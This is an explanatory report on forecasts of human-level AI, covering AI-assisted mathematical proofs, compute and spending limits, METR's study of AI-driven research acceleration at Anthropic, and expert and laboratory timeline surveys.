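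Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human skill depends on having a body and on practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He was mainly criticizing AI built from explicit rules, and his argument is weaker against systems that learn from examples. Roger Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. He thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concludes that their minds cannot be computers. Critics reply that the argument works only if mathematicians are consistent and can know that they are.

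In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the human mind is part of a complex system that no mathematical model can describe well enough for a computer to emulate it. But AGI would have to match what people can do, which need not involve emulating how they do it.

These arguments are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Someone who gives them a 10% chance of being right should reduce their probability of AGI by any given year by a tenth, for example from 50% to 45%. But they have no reason to change the date by which they expect AGI, if it is possible, from 2030 to 2050. People who make these arguments also rarely name an ordinary task that machines will fail. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a form of scepticism that does not assume human abilities depend on something no machine could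 reproduce. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast AI will progress and how far its effects will reach.

### Mathematics as a test of whether AI can produce anything new

People who say that models only recombine their training data often conclude that models cannot discover anything. Mathematics is a good place to test that conclusion, because training data cannot contain a proof of a problem that is still open.

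Benchmarks cannot settle whether scaling present methods will reach human level. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level problems, but the people who set them already know the answers. Early claims that AI had solved open problems were misleading. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* explains that the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. Later that month the company Harmonic announced that its system had proved Erdős problem 124, open for more than 30 years. The system had proved it, but in an easier version where Erdős had left out a condition.

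The results of autumn 2026 are of a different order.

| Result | Evidence so far | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, September | OpenAI wrote out its results in a form a computer can check | Official recognition; a dispute over unpublished work |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | Many include computer-checkable proofs | Mathematicians have thousands of pages to read |
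| Riemann hypothesis, November | Several independent programs accepted the complete proof | Human understanding; publication; the prize |

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and that many people consider the result credible. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the route he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already taking with AI's help. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had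 shared with its tools, but the company denies this. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can complete a very hard proof than that it can come up with the approach.

One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see the weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime and found what followed "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

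### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.

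The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled without errors. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, since a correct proof of a subtly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had already published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit his proof.

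Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also cover a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. If the proof is invalid, all of these programs must have failed to catch the error.

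In early December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human fully understood the proof. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). These delays in understanding and recognition do not bear on whether the theorem is true.

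It is harder to establish how much of the discovery was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he says that he chose the direction, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on counting some zeros several times. Ordinary whole numbers offer no obvious equivalent, so the method imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

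*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) gives more weight to the human contribution. Marcus argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, and notes that the work took months of expert guidance. Claude's earlier record partly supports him. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis. The attempt produced a new partial result, but Anthropic did not expect the methods used to lead to a proof.

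Marcus also wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long and that he had heard of no new techniques in it. The page count seems to come from a joke for which Alpöge later apologised. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", but mathematicians will need time to judge how new they are. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

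Models can now contribute to new work, but they may still need a person to choose the problem and a promising line of attack. Nobody has shown that either Claude or Alpöge would have found the proof without the other.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

The sceptics' best reply is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof are right once in 1,000 tries. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of yielding a proof that is correct and identified as such. If the checker instead accepts 1% of wrong proofs, it will pass about five correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted proof has only about one chance in 11 of being right. Checking also matters in training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts.

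Marcus points out that Lean and Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics, have no counterpart in medicine, business or robotics. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, an impressive feat that led to little else. The comparison is only partly fair, since Claude models also write software and do office work, while Deep Blue could only play chess. But his point about checking stands, because no program can check whether a contract was well negotiated, and the results of a business decision may take years to appear and have many causes.

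Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, instead concludes from the same fact that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover much more than mathematics, although tests in other fields are rarely as exact as Lean. Even the coding tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct solutions.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned that the testable tasks include improving AI itself. Some AI research is testable, because a program can measure how quickly a small model trains or how many tokens it predicts correctly. The choice of which research question deserves a year's work is much harder to test.

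## Can compute, money and automated research close the gap within a few years?

Developers cannot keep multiplying their training compute forever, because each increase costs more than the last. How soon AI reaches human level therefore depends partly on when spending stops multiplying and partly on whether AI that helps with AI research can make up for the slowdown.

### How long can training compute keep growing?

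In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months and a thousandfold in five years. Epoch AI examined four possible limits and estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

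| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 times |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 45,000 times |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 100,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10^31 | 1.5 million times |

Power is the tightest limit because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Epoch AI expected the largest data-centre campuses to draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and thought developers could use more power by spreading one training run over several sites. Latency limits speed because training steps must happen in sequence, and each takes a minimum time for signals to pass through every layer of the network. Beyond a certain point, more chips cannot shorten the run. All four estimates have wide ranges, but even the tightest leaves room for fourfold growth until about 2030.

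Money may be a tighter limit than any of these. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If that growth continued, the four companies would spend about $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. If spending levelled off and chips gave 40% more computation per dollar each year, a tenfold increase in compute would take about seven years.

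Investors will pay for growth as long as they expect revenue to follow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Two firms with equal starting revenue, one growing 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, would together grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither had sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it earns most of the revenue.

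### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave developers a cheap way to improve models in 2024 and 2025 because they had spent so little on it before. If it takes up 1% of the training budget, spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns on reinforcement learning are also poor. He compared two curves that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By this reading, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions.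 Ord concluded that developers had already used up most of the gains that took little compute.

Epoch AI's *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025) predicted a milder slowdown. It expected the very fast growth of reinforcement learning compute to slow, perhaps within a year, to the fourfold annual growth of training compute as a whole. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, likewise predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. Ord's curves describe one company's method at one time, and better algorithms or practice problems could get more from the same compute.

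Measured progress sped up while developers were expanding reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. But a developer can raise reinforcement learning from a tiny share of its budget to a large one only once, so the acceleration does not show that the same method will produce another.

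### A simple model of the feedback loop

Developers also improve models by raising software efficiency, the level of ability they get from a given amount of compute. If AI systems do the research, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more or better systems, which can then look for the next gain. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work.

Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes k times as much research as the one before, and that after each doubling the AI researchers get through g times as much research per month. If one doubling takes T months, the next takes

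T × k / g

Progress accelerates when g is larger than k and slows when g is smaller. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, doubling efficiency doubles the research, so g is 2. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in every case.

| Doubling | k = 1.6, g = 2 | k = 2.5, g = 2 | k = 1.6, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
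| Third | 3.8 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| **Total** | **20.2** | **49.2** | **34.3** |

If the pattern in the left-hand column continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after 30 months. That is impossible, so k would have to rise at some point, but the model does not determine when.

The right-hand column shows the effect of scarce compute. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and if they all share the same chips, twice as many researchers may do only one and a half times as much research. Ideas get harder at the same rate as in the left-hand column, but progress now slows. Efficiency gains ease the shortage somewhat by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and a company can buy more chips. But methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so some experiments have to be nearly as big as the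 final training run.

Researchers usually express k through r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. An r above 1 corresponds to a k below 2. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This corresponds to a k of about 1.8, with a range from 5.7 down to 1.2. The range includes both rapid acceleration and a quick fade, so settling the question with this model would require better data from inside the companies.

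### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether such a loop has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

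The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

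| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

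The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

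METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the rise in Anthropic's pace of progress from 1 to 1.9 times its earlier level, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times that level. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

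Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them, according to Infobae. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed to earlier research showing that people judge such effects badly.

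Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the company might be only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work on a project twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The other 45% might include waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

People still direct AI research. METR heard that AI speeds it up mainly as an assistant, and understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

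If the doubling is real and lasts, it shortens the remaining time even without further acceleration. A level of ability that would have taken six years to reach at the old rate would take a little over three at 1.9 times that rate, 4.6 years at 1.3 times and two years at three times. But these figures apply to tasks like those in the AECI. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

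METR also lists reasons it could be underestimating the speed-up. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, more automation could add to the acceleration, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study, and it took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long. Bot Mutiny lists some of the material METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need these to estimate k and g in the model above.

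Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

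Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and critics have questioned its independence because it needs companies' permission to do such studies. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. During the project, one of its team members received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. According to Mother Jones, METR's new rules would require someone in that position to withdraw from the project. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

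Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated the speed-up in public, at least in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

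This matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog thezvi that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has since passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

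### Did AI research assistants cause the speed-up?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, which is that the company may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so about a year later. Few people credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024. If this explanation is right, each company's rate of progress doubled once, and the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

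OpenAI's own data fit this explanation quite well. Mother Jones reports that research OpenAI released in November found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a measure similar to the AECI. Yet many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect.

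dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. The points fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump by itself does not fit, so this version still includes some acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz makes a related point on thezvi: the public models alone can look like one jump at an otherwise unchanged rate, and the unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain.

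These explanations predict different results over the next year. A late start in reinforcement learning should raise the rate once and then leave it steady, while a strong feedback loop should keep raising it. METR has said that some growth rates have risen further, which points towards a loop, but the evidence for this is not public. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic has likely sped up and that AI has plausibly contributed. It supports the 80% figure much more weakly, and it does not show that the acceleration is causing further acceleration.

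### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is little evidence for such a forecast, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest.

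Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers more than doubled their output, even though coding is only part of their job. He assumes that each line is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose that research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code. Eight times as much code would then double output if all of it were useful, since 2³ is 8. If half of it were padding, the amount of useful code would grow only fourfold and output would rise by 59%.

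OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam is more sceptical, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks (the length of task its systems can complete 80% of the time) has grown much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest.

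### Research judgement

Fast coding does not help much if a laboratory tests the wrong ideas, so judgement about what to test becomes more valuable as coding gets faster. A laboratory with enough compute for 20 experiments a month, where one idea in 50 works, would find a useful idea every two and a half months on average. With a researcher who could pick ideas that work one time in ten, it would find two a month on the same chips. An agent that writes the code for each experiment in a minute would change neither figure, because the chips are already busy.

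Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

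Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. The result is consistent with METR's experience that models were clearly weaker at designing new AI evaluations than at coding. But those designs have improved within a year, so models' judgement may be improving too, though it lags behind their coding.

An AI with poor judgement could still speed up research by trying far more ideas, if each test needed little compute. But when a single test requires a large training run, a few bad choices can use up the budget.

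### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Companies may also choose to go more slowly than they could. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed.

The effect depends on what the companies slow down. In the left-hand column of the feedback table, five doublings of efficiency take 20 months. A six-month pause in all research would make that 26 months, and doing research at half speed throughout would make it 40. Keeping research at its starting speed, so that better AI no longer speeds it up, would make it almost eight years, because each doubling would take 1.6 times as long as the one before.

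A pause that covers only large training runs would delay AGI by less than the length of the pause, because researchers could keep looking for better algorithms and apply them when training resumed. If only one company slowed down, it would fall behind, and the date of the first AGI would depend on its rivals.

A slowdown would also make the evidence harder to interpret. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, sceptics will not be justified in concluding that present methods were inadequate unless developers were trying to go as fast as they could.

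## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Published forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. In late 2024, researchers answering the longest-running survey gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in spring 2026 expected it around 2050. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters considered different questions and partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

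### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, inviting people who have published at leading AI venues. The best-known question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and they estimate when HLMI will be possible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

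Over four surveys of AI researchers, the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of being achieved moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 in the title answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published their answers only in September 2026.

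These years come out of a calculation, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out. Some respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Others give the probability that it will be feasible by certain dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's answers and then averages the curves:

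F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here N is the number of respondents and Fᵢ(t) is the probability of HLMI by year t on respondent i's curve. The published date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

Fitting a curve to a respondent's answers can yield a date that the respondent never gave. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. A curve that assumes the same chance of HLMI arriving each year, if it hasn't already, matches those answers and reaches 50% after 66 years.

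Averaging can also turn a small shift of opinion into a large change in the forecast date. Suppose 49 of 100 researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive within 10 years, while the other 51 are certain it will take between 50 and 60. The average probability stays at 49% from year 10 to year 50 and passes 50% just after that. If two of the 51 switch to the earlier forecast, the average passes 50% before year 10. Real opinions are less polarised, but the 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023 does not mean that a typical researcher's estimate moved by 12 years.

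AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the probability curve instead of the median alone. Its reanalysis, which covers questions about both tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the surveyed researchers' beliefs more fairly than any single year.

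### How wording moves the date by decades

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any job, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They put the chance of all occupations being fully automatable at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

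The two dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the tasks that make up any job. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents really expected such machines to go unused for generations. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions were about what is feasible.

The order of the questions may explain some of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for automating all occupations. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts had respondents consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably choose a later year than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. In the December 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years, with HLMI at 2042 and all occupations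 at 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors do not know why it is so large.

Forecasts also vary with the form of the answer. People who estimate the probability of human-level AI by set years tend to imply later arrival dates than people who name the years themselves.

Either 2042 or 2098 could therefore be quoted as the researchers' forecast from the same survey, depending on the question. The direction of change is more trustworthy than either year. Forecasts on both questions moved earlier, and the date for automating all occupations went from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

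### A standing panel, a forecasting site and a quick poll

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The institute also surveys "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results on AGI from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

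The institute's strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

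People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. This method lets the institute settle questions that have no objective test, but a forecast about what a panel will say differs from a forecast about AI. In an earlier report, the institute presented an answer about the share of panelists who would choose a "rapid" scenario as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the report after a critic writing as titotal objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

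In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". The earlier milestone combines a text-based Turing test, two exams and an old video game. The later one requires a harder Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car, so a system could do most office work and still fail because it lacked the dexterity to build the car.

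The newest poll of researchers is also the least rigorous. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it learned. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median respondent expected it by about 2031. Yet 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must expect one soon or think it has already happened.

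### What the heads of the laboratories have said

In a summary of the panel's first results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the experts with the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The leaders' individual statements are less precise than that range suggests.

In a Bloomberg interview in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That October, he set a company goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said OpenAI might fail completely to meet it.

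Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can work for days or weeks by itself. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that such a system could be as little as one or two years away but might take much longer.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities people have will exist by the end of the decade. According to a Tom's Guide headline that April, he said human-level AI "could" arrive by 2028. The two statements are compatible, since an event with a 50% chance by 2030 might have a 25% chance by 2028. Amodei's "as little as" also describes an early possibility, so comparing it with a survey median exaggerates the difference between the forecasts.

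### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two years. The project's forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. In December 2025, its new model forecast an automated coder for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034 (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his team's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*.

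The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. He changed his forecast mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than expected and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

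On 10 November, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company with an SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast was a large change, as Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030 and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Its forecasters also gave between a 35% and 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

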